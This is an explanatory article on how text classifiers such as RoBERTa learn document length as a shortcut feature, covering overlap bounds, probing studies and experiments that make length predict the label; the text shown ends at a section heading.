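# Sequence Length as a Shortcut in Text Classification

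## What it means for a classifier to learn length

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into classes, such as positive and negative reviews, after training on documents that people have labelled. If one class tends to have longer documents than the other, the classifier can get many labels right from length alone. This is called length learning, and it is a form of shortcut learning, in which a model does well on a dataset by using a pattern that has little to do with the task.

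In *Preventing RNN from Using Sequence Length as a Feature*, Baillargeon, Cossette and Lamontagne (2022) describe training a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one element at a time and updates an internal state, to separate catastrophic insurance claims from benign ones. Each claim file was a series of notes, averaging 300 notes for catastrophic claims and 50 for benign ones. When the researchers tried to extract the risk factors behind the catastrophic claims, they found that the network relied mainly on file length. They had noticed the difference in length while exploring the data, but knew of no earlier work warning that a network might exploit it.

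The gap arises because expensive claims tend to stay open longer. In *SMARTR*, a later study of a Canadian car insurer's files, Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2024) explain that most car claims concern bodywork and cost roughly what the insurer expects. The expensive ones come from bodily injuries, cost from $100,000 to several million dollars, and can take years to settle, while adjusters, lawyers and doctors keep adding notes. Insurers want to spot these claims early so that they can look after the injured person before the harm gets worse and set aside enough money. File length is a poor cue for this, because a catastrophic file may be no longer than any other in its first months, when the warning is needed.

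### From text to label

Before a classifier can process a document, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of tokens in the input is its sequence length. A file with more notes has more tokens, so the argument is the same whether one counts notes or tokens.

Many current classifiers use a transformer encoder, the architecture of models such as BERT and RoBERTa. The encoder represents each token as a list of numbers, adds information about the token's position, and passes the sequence through a stack of layers (12 in the base version of RoBERTa). Each layer uses self-attention to mix information between tokens, so a token's numbers come to depend on the other tokens in the document. The tokenizer adds an extra token, called the classification token, that doesn't represent a word. After the last layer, this token's numbers serve as a summary of the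 document, and a small component called the classification head turns them into a prediction.

Developers usually start with an encoder already trained on a huge body of unlabelled text and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on labelled documents for the task. Encoders have a maximum input size, 512 tokens for RoBERTa, and developers usually cut off whatever exceeds it. Documents of 600 and 6,000 tokens then reach the encoder at the same length, so any length cue has to come from the remaining text. Insurance files far exceed such limits. Baillargeon and Lamontagne report that files in the *SMARTR* corpus average 75 notes of 128 words each, and they encode the notes one by one before combining them.

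### Why an ordinary test hides the problem

A length shortcut is a learned rule that predicts the label from sequence length when length is not part of what the label means. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that shortcuts have no agreed formal definition. Some definitions include any feature that gives high accuracy on data like the training data but fails when the data change, while others include any feature whose correlation with the label is not causal. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a definition that fits length well: during training, the spurious part of the input carries information about the target beyond what the core part carries, and after deployment it carries none.

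All of these definitions depend on distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. The usual test contains no such shift, because developers shuffle their labelled documents, train on perhaps 80% of them and score the model on the rest. Both parts therefore have the same mix of documents, including the same difference in length between the classes. Suppose 90% of the negative reviews in a collection are longer than 100 words and 90% of the positive ones are shorter. The rule "long means negative" will then score about 90% on any random held-out part, but on a website where everybody writes long reviews, it will label every review negative.

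Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, explains this in terms of risk, the probability that a classifier mislabels a document. A held-out score estimates the risk on documents from the same corpus. This equals the risk in use only if the corpus resembles the documents the classifier is used on, and enlarging the corpus or the model does not remove the difference. Verma gives the example of a fake-news corpus whose real articles all come from one newswire. A fine-tuned encoder reached an F1 of 0.9995 on validation articles but only 0.689 on new topics with the same class proportions (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances false alarms against missed cases). Verma attributes the high scores to the newswire's editorial style rather than to length, but a classifier that relied on length would also score well on a random split.

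*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) describes an Urdu example in which a fake-news classifier may have learned length. In one news corpus, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. An encoder that Haroon fine-tuned on four fifths of this corpus scored an F1 of 0.929 on the remaining fifth. Haroon then tested a model trained on that corpus on a second one, in which both classes average 160 to 170 words. The model labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake, although half were real. (Haroon reports a macro F1, an average over both classes, of 0.005. Labelling almost all of a balanced corpus fake would give a macro F1 of about 0.33, so 0.005 is probably the score for the real class alone.) A model that had learned to label long articles fake would produce this pattern, but the two corpora also differ in topics and sources, so the result doesn't establish that length was the cause.

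### How much length alone can give away

The number of labels a length rule could get right depends on how far the two classes' full length distributions overlap, and averages such as 300 and 50 notes are not enough to determine this. In Haroon's first corpus, the mean length is 96 tokens but the median is only 39, because a minority of very long articles pulls the average up.

Write p₀(n) for the share of class 0 documents that have length n, and p₁(n) for the same share in class 1. The overlap is the sum, over all lengths, of the smaller of the two:

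OVL = Σₙ min(p₀(n), p₁(n))

It is 1, or 100%, when the distributions are identical and 0 when no length occurs in both classes.

Overlap fixes the best accuracy that any rule based on length alone can reach. Such a rule must give every document of length n the same label. If the two classes are equally large, choosing class 0 at length n gets a fraction p₀(n)/2 of all documents right, and choosing class 1 gets p₁(n)/2. The best rule takes the larger at every length, so its accuracy is ½ Σₙ max(p₀(n), p₁(n)). Now, the larger and the smaller share at any length add up to p₀(n) + p₁(n), and over all lengths these sums total 2. The larger shares therefore total 2 − OVL, which gives

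best length-only accuracy = 1 − OVL/2

To check the formula, suppose class 0 is 60% short, 30% medium and 10% long, and class 1 is 10% short, 30% medium and 60% long. The smaller shares at each length are 10%, 30% and 10%, so the overlap is 50% and the formula gives 75%. Adding the larger shares (60%, 30% and 60%) and halving the total also gives 75%.

In *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023) report an overlap of 92% in Amazon Polarity, a public dataset with 3.6 million product reviews for training. A classifier that uses only length can therefore reach an accuracy of at most 1 − 0.46, or 54%, which is four points above chance. A RoBERTa model that scores about 95% on these reviews must get most of its accuracy from something other than length. Baillargeon and Lamontagne also removed reviews to reduce the overlap. The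 ceiling for length alone rises to 75% at 50% overlap and to 100% at 0% overlap, where length completely determines the label. The model they trained on data with no overlap got every test review wrong when the length difference was reversed.

The ceiling describes what a network could learn from the data, but a given network may learn less. Baillargeon and colleagues trained an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, on 10,000 sequences of random numbers whose classes differed only in length. The table compares their results with the ceiling.

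| Overlap | Best length-only accuracy | LSTM accuracy on random input |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 51% |
| 50% | 75% | 71% |
| 10% | 95% | 95% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

They conclude that the problem may appear once overlap drops below 80%, but the comparison suggests more caution. At 80% overlap, a rule based on length alone already scores ten points above chance. This LSTM had gained almost none of that advantage after ten passes through its training data. A different network or a longer training run might gain more.

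When classes differ in size, as in insurance, each share in the formula must be weighted by the size of its class, and the baseline is the score from always guessing the larger class. If the distributions cross more than once, the best rule may need several cut-offs. In a small sample, few texts have any given length, so the measured overlap is too low and the ceiling too high. Grouping neighbouring lengths reduces this error.

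### Where length differences come from

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a feature can come to correlate with a label without defining it, and all three apply to length.

The label itself may produce the difference in length. *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks* (2025) describes an arbitration archive in which expert opinions have a median of 38.8 pages and documents in the class "Other" a median of one. Expert opinions are long by nature, and the legal experts involved thought that length could be a good way to distinguish the classes. The insurance files are similar, since a severe injury keeps a claim open and an open claim collects notes. Length is a fair cue in such cases only if the difference is present when the classifier has to decide.

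Length and label may both depend on a common cause, usually the source of the text. Haroon attributes the length gap in the first Urdu corpus to how the articles were collected, since the real items tend to be brief wire dispatches and the fabricated stories tend to be longer opinion pieces. Falsehood itself does not require 117 words, and the correlation would no longer hold if the real news came from a magazine.

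The link may also arise from selection, when the choice of which documents to keep depends on label and length together. A company might archive every complaint but only the compliments short enough to print in its newsletter. Short messages in the archive would then be more likely than long ones to be compliments, even if customers wrote complaints and compliments of the same length. Grunenwald and colleagues created such a link in a set of film descriptions by keeping mostly long descriptions of romances and short descriptions of thrillers. A simple classifier on top of a frozen encoder scored 79.4% on descriptions selected in the same way, but 20.9% on short descriptions of romances and long descriptions of thrillers.

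Baillargeon and Lamontagne believe that most public datasets do not have this problem and that private collections in insurance and medicine are more likely to have it. The 92% overlap in Amazon Polarity supports their view of public datasets. But they did not survey public datasets, and the Urdu corpus, which is public, has a 3.4-fold difference in average length.

### Early findings in benchmark datasets

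Researchers had found length cues before the insurance case, in datasets of single sentences that crowd workers were paid to write. In natural language inference, a model classifies whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). For the SNLI dataset, workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) reports that the median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones had 7 or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer were entailments. If length were unrelated to the label, each of these shares would be about a third.

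"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" suggests that workers made entailments by deleting words from the premise. The data partly support this. 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contained only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 67% of SNLI labels right, but it could use word choice as well as length, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of length. Length mattered less in MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources.

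Story endings gave weaker evidence. The Story Cloze Test asks a system to choose the right ending for a four-sentence story from two candidates. Cai, Tu and Gimpel reported in 2017 that picking the longer ending beat chance. In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) found that right endings averaged 8.7 tokens and wrong ones 8.5. That difference is very unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but it barely helps a classifier. One given the token count and scores for sentiment and sentence complexity reached 50.3%, where chance is 50%. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless told the writers of a new version of the test to keep the two endings within two or three words of each other.

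Dataset builders have since adopted checks of this kind. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports the score of a rule that labels the longest hypotheses entailment, the middle ones contradiction and the shortest neutral. The rule scored 51.02% before filtering. After filtering, it scored 39.02% on the normal set and 54.04% on the hard set, and the paper attributes the higher score to a surplus of entailments. In SNLI, entailments were the short hypotheses, so a classifier that learned the length shortcut from one dataset would make errors by applying it to the other.

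Large language models can also pick up length as a cue from the examples in a prompt. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, put 16 labelled examples into a model's prompt, long ones from one class and short ones from the other. Accuracy fell on inputs whose length did not match the examples of their class. On one inference dataset, a difference of about three tokens in average length was enough to cause this drop.

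## How a transformer can measure the length of its input

A transformer processes all the tokens of a document at once and has no component that counts them. It can still recover the document's length because self-attention computes averages, and an average over n tokens involves dividing by n.

### A length detector in one layer

Each layer of a transformer encoder has several self-attention heads (12 in the base version of BERT) and a small feed-forward neural network. Each head computes weighted averages over the tokens, and the feed-forward network processes each token separately. Together, one head and one feed-forward network can classify a document as short or long.

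To set its weights, a head computes a "query" vector for the token that receives information and a "key" vector for each token that supplies it. Multiplying the query by each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The head then outputs the average of the tokens' "value" vectors under these weights. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, wrote out the parameters of a small transformer by hand and set one head's queries and keys to zero. Every score is then 0, exp(0) is 1, and each of the n tokens plus the classification token gets the same weight, 1/(n+1). If the value is 1 for the classification token and 0 for every other token, the head outputs

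1 × 1/(n+1) + n × 0 × 1/(n+1) = 1/(n+1)

This number does not depend on which words the document contains or where they appear. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of such hand-built parts, lists it as a basic component.

For a document of 60 tokens the head outputs 1/61, or 0.0164, and for one of 125 tokens it outputs 1/126, or 0.0079. The feed-forward network has to turn this small difference into a decision. It can do so with two units that apply the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Yang and colleagues give the recipe, in which ε is the width of the zone where the answer is neither yes nor no:

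f(x) = [ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ε)] / ε

This is 0 when x is 0 or less, 1 when x is at least ε, and linear in between. Setting x = 1/(n+1) − 1/126 and ε = 1/61 − 1/126 ≈ 0.0085 separates the two example lengths.

| Tokens (n) | Head output, 1/(n+1) | Threshold output, f |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0476 | 1 |
| 60 | 0.0164 | 1 |
| 92 | 0.0108 | 0.33 |
| 125 | 0.0079 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.0020 | 0 |

The classification head only has to map 1 to one label and 0 to the other. A sharper cut-off needs a smaller ε and therefore larger parameters, since the network divides by ε. A precise cut-off is harder to achieve for long documents because each extra token changes the attention head's output less. Going from 10 to 11 tokens changes it by 0.0076, but going from 500 to 501 changes it by only 0.000004. The detector can therefore separate a short document from a long one far more easily than it can separate two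 long documents of different lengths.

Hand-built parameters can prove that a transformer is able to represent a rule, but the transformer may not learn that rule in training. Chiang and Cholak used their head in a network that decides whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The network was right on every test string, at lengths from 1 to 1,000, but transformers they trained in the ordinary way couldn't learn the task, which is much more complex than applying a single length threshold.

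A recurrent network can count more directly. A unit that adds 1 to its state at every step ends up holding the input's length, n, and the step from 500 to 501 is as large as the step from 10 to 11. The LSTM that Baillargeon and colleagues trained on random numbers learned length, which was the only thing it could learn from them. Trained networks may not contain such a unit, though. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (Moon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work that looked for single units tracking length in LSTMs and found none.

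### Positions, end tokens and truncation

RoBERTa and BERT also add a position embedding to each token, a vector that depends only on the token's position. The vector for position 100 enters the computation only if the document has at least 100 tokens. A head that gives most of its weight to late positions could therefore detect long documents without relying on 1/(n+1). The evidence for this mechanism is indirect.

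Both models also put a special token at the end of the input. Its position equals the document's length, give or take a special token, so an attention head could copy that position to the classification token. Experiments on BERT have shown that the end token encodes length, but they have not shown that a classifier gets the length from that token.

Truncation at the maximum input size limits how well any of these methods can measure length. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) reports that it happens without warning. With a limit of 512 tokens, the averaging head's output never falls below about 1/512. Baillargeon and Lamontagne plot the length distributions of Yelp reviews, and the truncated reviews form a spike at the maximum. A classifier can still learn to associate a full window with one class, so truncation preserves most of the difference between a text of 100 tokens and one of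 1,000.

Truncation merges all lengths above the limit into one. This can only raise the overlap or leave it unchanged, so by the overlap formula it cannot raise the best length-only accuracy. Suppose half the documents in each class have 100 tokens, while the other half have 600 tokens in class 0 and 6,000 in class 1. The overlap is 50% before truncation and 100% after it, so the best length-only accuracy falls from 75% to 50%. The truncated text may still contain clues to the original length, such as a final sentence that breaks off. Encoding a long file in pieces, as Baillargeon and Lamontagne did with insurance notes, avoids truncation, but the number of pieces may become a length cue when the system combines them.

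### What probes recover

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes for each token at each layer. The network stays fixed during this training. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information about the property, although the network may not use it.

Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, probed BERT for the number of words in a sentence. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of all tokens except padding and the classification token, and they rounded the probe's estimate to a whole number. The estimate was exactly right for 91% of sentences at the first layer and 44% at the last. In the higher layers, the special end token and the full stop contributed most to the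 estimates, while common words such as "the" no longer carried information about their position. RoBERTa showed very similar patterns. The probe was scored on exact counts, but a length shortcut needs only a rough estimate, so the last layer may still hold enough information for one.

Newer probes mostly concern decoder models, which generate text one token at a time. In a decoder, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an averaging head would produce a running count. Moon and colleagues had models from the Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5 families summarise sentences, and trained probes to predict how many tokens the model had generated so far. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. Probes on the second layer's attention output scored 0.94 or higher in all but one of the 27 combinations of model and prompt in their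 main comparison. Probes on the first layer's attention output also did well, but adding that layer's input embeddings to the output lowered R² to 0.32 or less. Moon and colleagues conclude that the embeddings hold little information about length and that the layers build it up.

Moon and colleagues also multiplied the units most closely related to length by different factors. Negative factors made some models write longer summaries, and positive factors could make the summaries shorter. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because it shows that changing those units changes what the model does. But the experiment tested when a model stops writing, not how it classifies a document, and the intervention failed in models with grouped-query attention unless the researchers fine-tuned them first.

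Counting existing text is easier for a decoder than planning the length of new text. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, probed Qwen2.5-7B for the length of its whole response. The probe did well as early as layer 2 at the last generated token, but it recovered almost nothing before about layer 10 at the first token, when the rest of the response had not been generated. A classifier receives the whole document as input, so its early layers could be enough to measure length.

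Some architectures keep much less of this information. Ravishankar, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-PROBE*, trained probes to sort sentences into six length bands. On English sentences from Wikipedia, accuracy was 70% and 74% for two encoders with attention, 51% and 38% for two recurrent ones, and 22% and 21% for two convolutional ones, which slide filters of fixed size over the text. Ravishankar and colleagues suggest that these filters store little about length because they cover only a few words at a time, and that max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each component, discards more of the length information. The English results fit the first explanation better, because the convolutional encoder with average pooling did no better than the one with max pooling. Both convolutional encoders were also about a tenth the size of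 the others.

### Length in pooled embeddings

Many systems use mean pooling, which represents a document by the average of its tokens' final vectors instead of by the classification token. Several traces of the document's length can remain in this average, even after dividing by the number of tokens.

Padding is the crudest way a transformer can measure length. To process documents in batches, developers add padding tokens to the shorter ones until all have the same length. An attention mask tells the model which tokens are padding. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) follows the standard practice of averaging only over the other tokens. If a developer forgets the mask and pads every document to 512 tokens, padding makes up 88% of the average for a 60-token document and 76% for a 125-token one. The pooled vector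 would then reveal the length almost directly. This programming error is possible, but none of the experiments here demonstrated it.

Even with a correct mask, averaging changes a vector's size. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, treat a text as the average μ of k sentence vectors, each of length 1. If C is the average cosine distance between the sentences (1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors), then

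‖μ‖² = 1 − C × (k − 1)/k

With C = 0.5, the average has a size of 0.87 for two sentences, 0.74 for ten and 0.71 for a hundred. It shrinks as the text grows, mostly over the first ten sentences. Its size also depends on how varied the sentences are. For ten sentences with C = 0.1, it is 0.95.

Gao and colleagues argue that embeddings of long texts crowd together mainly because the texts vary in meaning, which they call semantic shift, and that length matters less. In one experiment, every text consisted of ten sentences from scientific papers, either neighbouring or further apart. The more the sentences in a text differed, the further the text's embedding lay from the embeddings of those sentences (a rank correlation of 0.88).

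Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and measured the average cosine similarity between comments. With mean-pooled embeddings from DeBERTa, an encoder related to BERT, similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, an encoder trained to place similar texts close together, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With a third encoder, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend. Under DeBERTa and BGE, the embeddings of longer comments were also closer to the average direction of the whole collection.

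The experiment keeps author and topic fixed, but a 150-word text also contains more content than a ten-word one, so semantic shift could explain part of the result. A classifier could exploit the difference whatever its cause. The size of the difference depends on the encoder, as the result for mpnet shows.

A single component of a text's vector can closely track the text's length. SONAR is a text autoencoder, a model that compresses a text into one vector from which it can reconstruct the text. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that one of the 768 components of SONAR's vectors had a correlation of −0.956 with the number of tokens across 790 texts, while the correlations for 100 randomly chosen components averaged 0.20 in absolute value. Length information helps an autoencoder reconstruct a text, so training can favor storing it. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) tested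 a different embedding on 4,410 examples and found no component strongly correlated with length. A classifier might still get a length cue from that embedding by combining many weakly correlated components.

### Which part of RoBERTa learns the cue

Probes and hand-built heads don't show which part of a classifier picks up length during training. Baillargeon and Lamontagne divided RoBERTa into its embeddings, its 12 encoder layers and its classification head, and trained each part in isolation for ten passes through data in which length determined the label. They tested the resulting models on the original test set and on two subsets of it. In the Gap-test, the classes differ in length in the same direction as in training, and the Reverse-test contains the remaining documents, in which the difference is reversed.

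| Part trained | Original test | Gap-test | Reverse-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 55% | 54% | 55% |
| Encoder layers | 56% | 100% | 0% |
| Classification head | 77% | 98% | 51% |

Training the encoder layers produced a model that classified by length alone, so it was right exactly when length indicated the correct label. Baillargeon and Lamontagne don't name the dataset, but the 56% accuracy on the original test matches their results for Yelp reviews. It is also the highest accuracy that length alone can achieve at the 88% overlap they report for Yelp, since 1 − 0.88/2 = 0.56.

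The classification head receives only the classification token's final vector. If the encoder kept its pretrained parameters, as training in isolation implies, this vector contained information about length before training on the task. The head used both length and content. A rule based only on length would have scored 0% on the Reverse-test, and a rule based only on content would have scored about the same on both parts.

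Baillargeon and Lamontagne were surprised that the embeddings learned nothing, because the embeddings include the position vectors. But the embedding part is a lookup table. It gives each token one vector for its identity and one for its position, and it can't combine tokens or compare the last position with a cut-off. Training could have changed the vectors of late positions so that the fixed encoder layers passed a "long document" signal to the classification token, but this run didn't find such a solution. The encoder layers can combine tokens, so they could measure length using the pretrained position vectors or the averaging route, which needs no positions. The experiment doesn't show which they used.

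Each row comes from a single training run. One run is enough to show that the encoder layers can learn a length rule without changes to the other parts, and a gap between 100% and 0% is too wide to attribute to chance. One run is much weaker evidence that the embeddings can't learn such a rule, because a different learning rate or random starting point might have changed the result. The head's 51% could also vary between runs, so it is a poor measure of how heavily such a head relies on length.

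## Experiments that make length predict the label

In natural data, documents that differ in length usually differ in other ways too. For example, the fake and real articles in Haroon's first Urdu corpus came from different kinds of sources. To isolate the effect of length, researchers take a dataset in which length barely predicts the label and select training documents so that it does.

### Separating the classes completely

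Baillargeon and Lamontagne made length predict the label in four public datasets. Two of them, Amazon Polarity and Yelp Polarity, contain positive and negative reviews. Yelp Polarity has about 500,000 reviews. The other two require a model to judge pairs of texts. MultiNLI (MNLI) has 433,000 pairs with the three inference labels. QNLI has 116,000 pairs of a question and a sentence, labeled by whether the sentence contains the answer ("entailment") or not.

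They measured length in tokens and chose cut-offs for each dataset. For the reviews, they took the cut-off at which a classifier that uses only length is most accurate. For the text pairs, they took the lengths that divide the training set into thirds (MNLI) or halves (QNLI). They then removed every training document on the wrong side of a cut-off for its class.

| Dataset | What the altered training set contains |
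|---|---|
| Amazon | Positive reviews below 92 tokens, negative reviews above |
| Yelp | Positive reviews below 127 tokens, negative reviews above |
| MNLI | Entailments up to 31 tokens, neutral pairs of 32 to 45, contradictions above 45 |
| QNLI | Entailments up to 48 tokens, non-entailments above 48 |

This removes nearly half of the Amazon reviews but leaves about 1.9 million, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the results that follow.

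Baillargeon and Lamontagne divided the test documents by the same rules, so the Gap-test for reviews contains the short positive and long negative ones, and the Reverse-test contains the rest. They fine-tuned RoBERTa once on each unaltered training set, as a control, and once on each altered set.

| Dataset | Training set | Original test | Gap-test | Reverse-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Unaltered | 94.7% | 95.1% | 94.1% |
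| Amazon | Altered | 53.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Yelp | Unaltered | 97.6% | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| Yelp | Altered | 56.0% | 100% | 0% |
| MNLI | Unaltered | 82.9% | 82.1% | 83.3% |
| MNLI | Altered | 34.1% | 100% | 13.3% |
| QNLI | Unaltered | 91.4% | 91.3% | 91.6% |
| QNLI | Altered | 46.3% | 100% | 0% |

In the controls, scores on the Gap-test and Reverse-test documents differ by at most 1.2 points, so the Reverse-test documents are not much harder. After training on the altered data, the models classified every Gap-test document correctly and, on three datasets, every Reverse-test document incorrectly. A model that had learned nothing would be right about half the time on a two-class task, so a score of 0% means the model chose the label that matches the length every time, regardless of the text's content.

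A developer with only the altered Amazon data would not notice the shortcut, because accuracy on a random held-out part of that data would be 100%, five points higher than the model trained on the full dataset achieved.

The same thing happened with other encoders. Baillargeon and Lamontagne trained four models for one pass over the altered Yelp data: RoBERTa base and large, Electra, which uses a different pretraining task, and BigBird, which accepts longer inputs. All four scored 100% on the Gap-test and between 56.4% and 57.6% on the original test. The paper lists their Reverse-test scores as 0.001% to 0.023%, but these are probably fractions, meaning 0.1% to 2.3%, since that would better explain the differences between the overall scores. Either way, a larger model or a different kind of pretraining gave almost no protection.

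### Where the overall accuracy comes from

Scores in the fifties on the original test might suggest that the altered models were close to guessing. In fact they followed a consistent rule that happens to be right slightly more than half the time. Every test document is in either the Gap-test or the Reverse-test, so if g is the share in the Gap-test,

original accuracy = g × Gap-test accuracy + (1 − g) × Reverse-test accuracy

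The Gap-test contains exactly the documents that the length rule labels correctly, so g is also the length rule's accuracy. For a model that scores 100% on one part and 0% on the other, the formula reduces to g. The altered Amazon model therefore gives g = 0.534, and the altered Yelp model g = 0.56.

These values match the ceilings that the overlap formula gives for length alone, 54% for Amazon and 56% for Yelp. *Reducing Sequence Length Learning Impacts on Transformer Models* (Baillargeon and Lamontagne, 2022), an earlier version of the study, also reports the best score for a single length cut-off, labelled as F1, which is 53.4% for Amazon and 55.9% for Yelp. The altered models performed almost exactly like a classifier that uses only the token count.

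On QNLI the length rule does worse than chance (g = 0.463), so entailed pairs in the full dataset must tend to be slightly longer than non-entailed ones. Word counts by Schoch and Ji confirm this, with averages of 50.0 for entailed pairs and 47.5 for non-entailed pairs. In the altered training set, however, all entailed pairs are short. RoBERTa must have learned the length rule from this altered set, since the rule contradicts the pattern in the full dataset.

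The formula also shows an error in the MNLI results. With three classes of similar size and cut-offs at thirds, about a third of the test pairs should be in the Gap-test, and the control scores imply the same share. A model that scored 100% on that third and 13.3% on the rest would score about 42% overall, but the paper reports 34.1%. A Reverse-test score of 1.3% would fit, so 13.3% may be a misprint. Either Reverse-test score is far below the 33% that guessing would give.

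Some of the Amazon figures are also doubtful. Baillargeon and colleagues had earlier trained an LSTM on Amazon reviews, keeping only positive reviews of up to 79 tokens and negative ones of at least 90. It scored 53.2% on the original test, 100% on the Gap-test and 7.0% on the Reverse-test. (When they edited the Reverse-test reviews to swap the classes' lengths, the LSTM scored 90.4%.) The 2022 version of the RoBERTa study gives the same three results for Amazon reviews with no overlap, and the later version changes 7% to 0%. The control scores for the LSTM and RoBERTa are also identical to one decimal place on all three tests. Two such different networks are unlikely to agree so closely, and one paper may contain figures copied from the other by mistake. The Yelp and QNLI results show the same effect and don't have this problem.

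### What happens when the classes overlap

Real classes seldom separate completely by length, so Baillargeon and Lamontagne repeated the review experiments with partial overlap, using two cut-offs instead of one. For 50% overlap on Amazon, for example, they kept negative reviews longer than 60 tokens and positive reviews shorter than 125. The training set then contains both classes between 60 and 125 tokens, only positive reviews below that range and only negative reviews above it.

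| Reviews | Overlap in training | Range with both classes (tokens) | Original test | Gap-test | Reverse-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 92% (unaltered) | All lengths | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Amazon | 80% | 40–200 | 88% | 97% | 77% |
| Amazon | 50% | 60–125 | 70% | 98% | 38% |
| Amazon | 25% | 70–85 | 60% | 99% | 15% |
| Yelp | 88% (unaltered) | All lengths | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Yelp | 80% | 30–360 | 94% | 99% | 89% |
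| Yelp | 50% | 90–230 | 75% | 99% | 43% |
| Yelp | 25% | 100–150 | 64% | 100% | 19% |

As overlap falls, Gap-test accuracy rises by a few points and Reverse-test accuracy drops sharply. Overall accuracy is again the weighted average of the two. On Amazon at 50% overlap, 0.534 × 98 + 0.466 × 38 = 70, which matches the reported accuracy. Compared with the control, Gap-test accuracy is three points higher and Reverse-test accuracy is 56 points lower, so the whole drop in overall accuracy comes from reviews whose length doesn't match their label.

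The table also allows a rough estimate of how the models combined length and content. Suppose a model classifies by length at lengths where its training set contained only one class, and by content at all other lengths. It will then get almost every Reverse-test review outside the shared range wrong and about 95% of those inside it right. Its Reverse-test accuracy is therefore about 0.95 × m, where m is the share of Reverse-test reviews inside the range.

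To estimate m, assume that the two classes had the same length distribution before the alteration, which is nearly true for both datasets. If the alteration removes a share t from each class, then m = 1 − 2t. Each class now has a share m/(1 − t) of its remaining reviews inside the range, and this share is the overlap. Solving for m gives

m = OVL / (2 − OVL)

If the alteration removes reviews from only one class, m equals OVL, so the true value lies between the two. The predicted Reverse-test accuracy is then 63% to 76% at 80% overlap, 32% to 48% at 50%, and 14% to 24% at 25%.

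The results at 50% and 25% overlap all fall within these ranges, as expected if the models used length wherever it determined the label in training and used content elsewhere. At 80% overlap, Amazon's 77% is at the edge of the range and Yelp's 89% is well above it. The Yelp model must have classified many very short or very long reviews by their content, even though length was enough to label such reviews in training. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference between Amazon and Yelp may partly be chance.

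### Why training favours length

A classifier lowers its training error by using any information that improves on what it already has. Bayes' rule shows how much length can contribute. Let p₁(n)/p₀(n) be the ratio of how common length n is in class 1 to how common it is in class 0, and let q₁(c)/q₀(c) be the same ratio for the content c. If the classes are equally large, and length and content are independent within each class, then

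log-odds of class 1 = log [p₁(n)/p₀(n)] + log [q₁(c)/q₀(c)]

The first term is the evidence from length and the second is the evidence from content. Class 1 is more likely when their sum is positive, and class 0 when it is negative.

If 60% of class 1 documents are long but only 10% of class 0 documents are, a long document has odds of 6 to 1 in favour of class 1, or a log-odds of 1.79. If its wording favours class 0 by 4 to 1, the wording contributes −1.39. The total is 0.41, or odds of 1.5 to 1 for class 1, so the best guess is class 1 despite the wording. If the wording favours class 0 by 19 to 1, it contributes −2.94, which brings the total to −1.15 and makes class 0 the best guess. A length difference of this size therefore changes the decision only for documents whose wording is fairly ambiguous.

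Training pushes neural networks towards the same answer, even though they don't calculate these ratios explicitly. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true label frequencies in the training distribution, including how those frequencies vary with length.

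When the two classes' lengths don't overlap, one of p₀(n) and p₁(n) is zero at every length. The evidence from length is then infinite, so no wording can outweigh it. A length rule mislabels none of the reviews in the altered training set, so relying entirely on length is the best possible strategy on that data. By comparison, RoBERTa mislabels about 5% of Amazon reviews when it has to rely on content.

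### How much follows from the design

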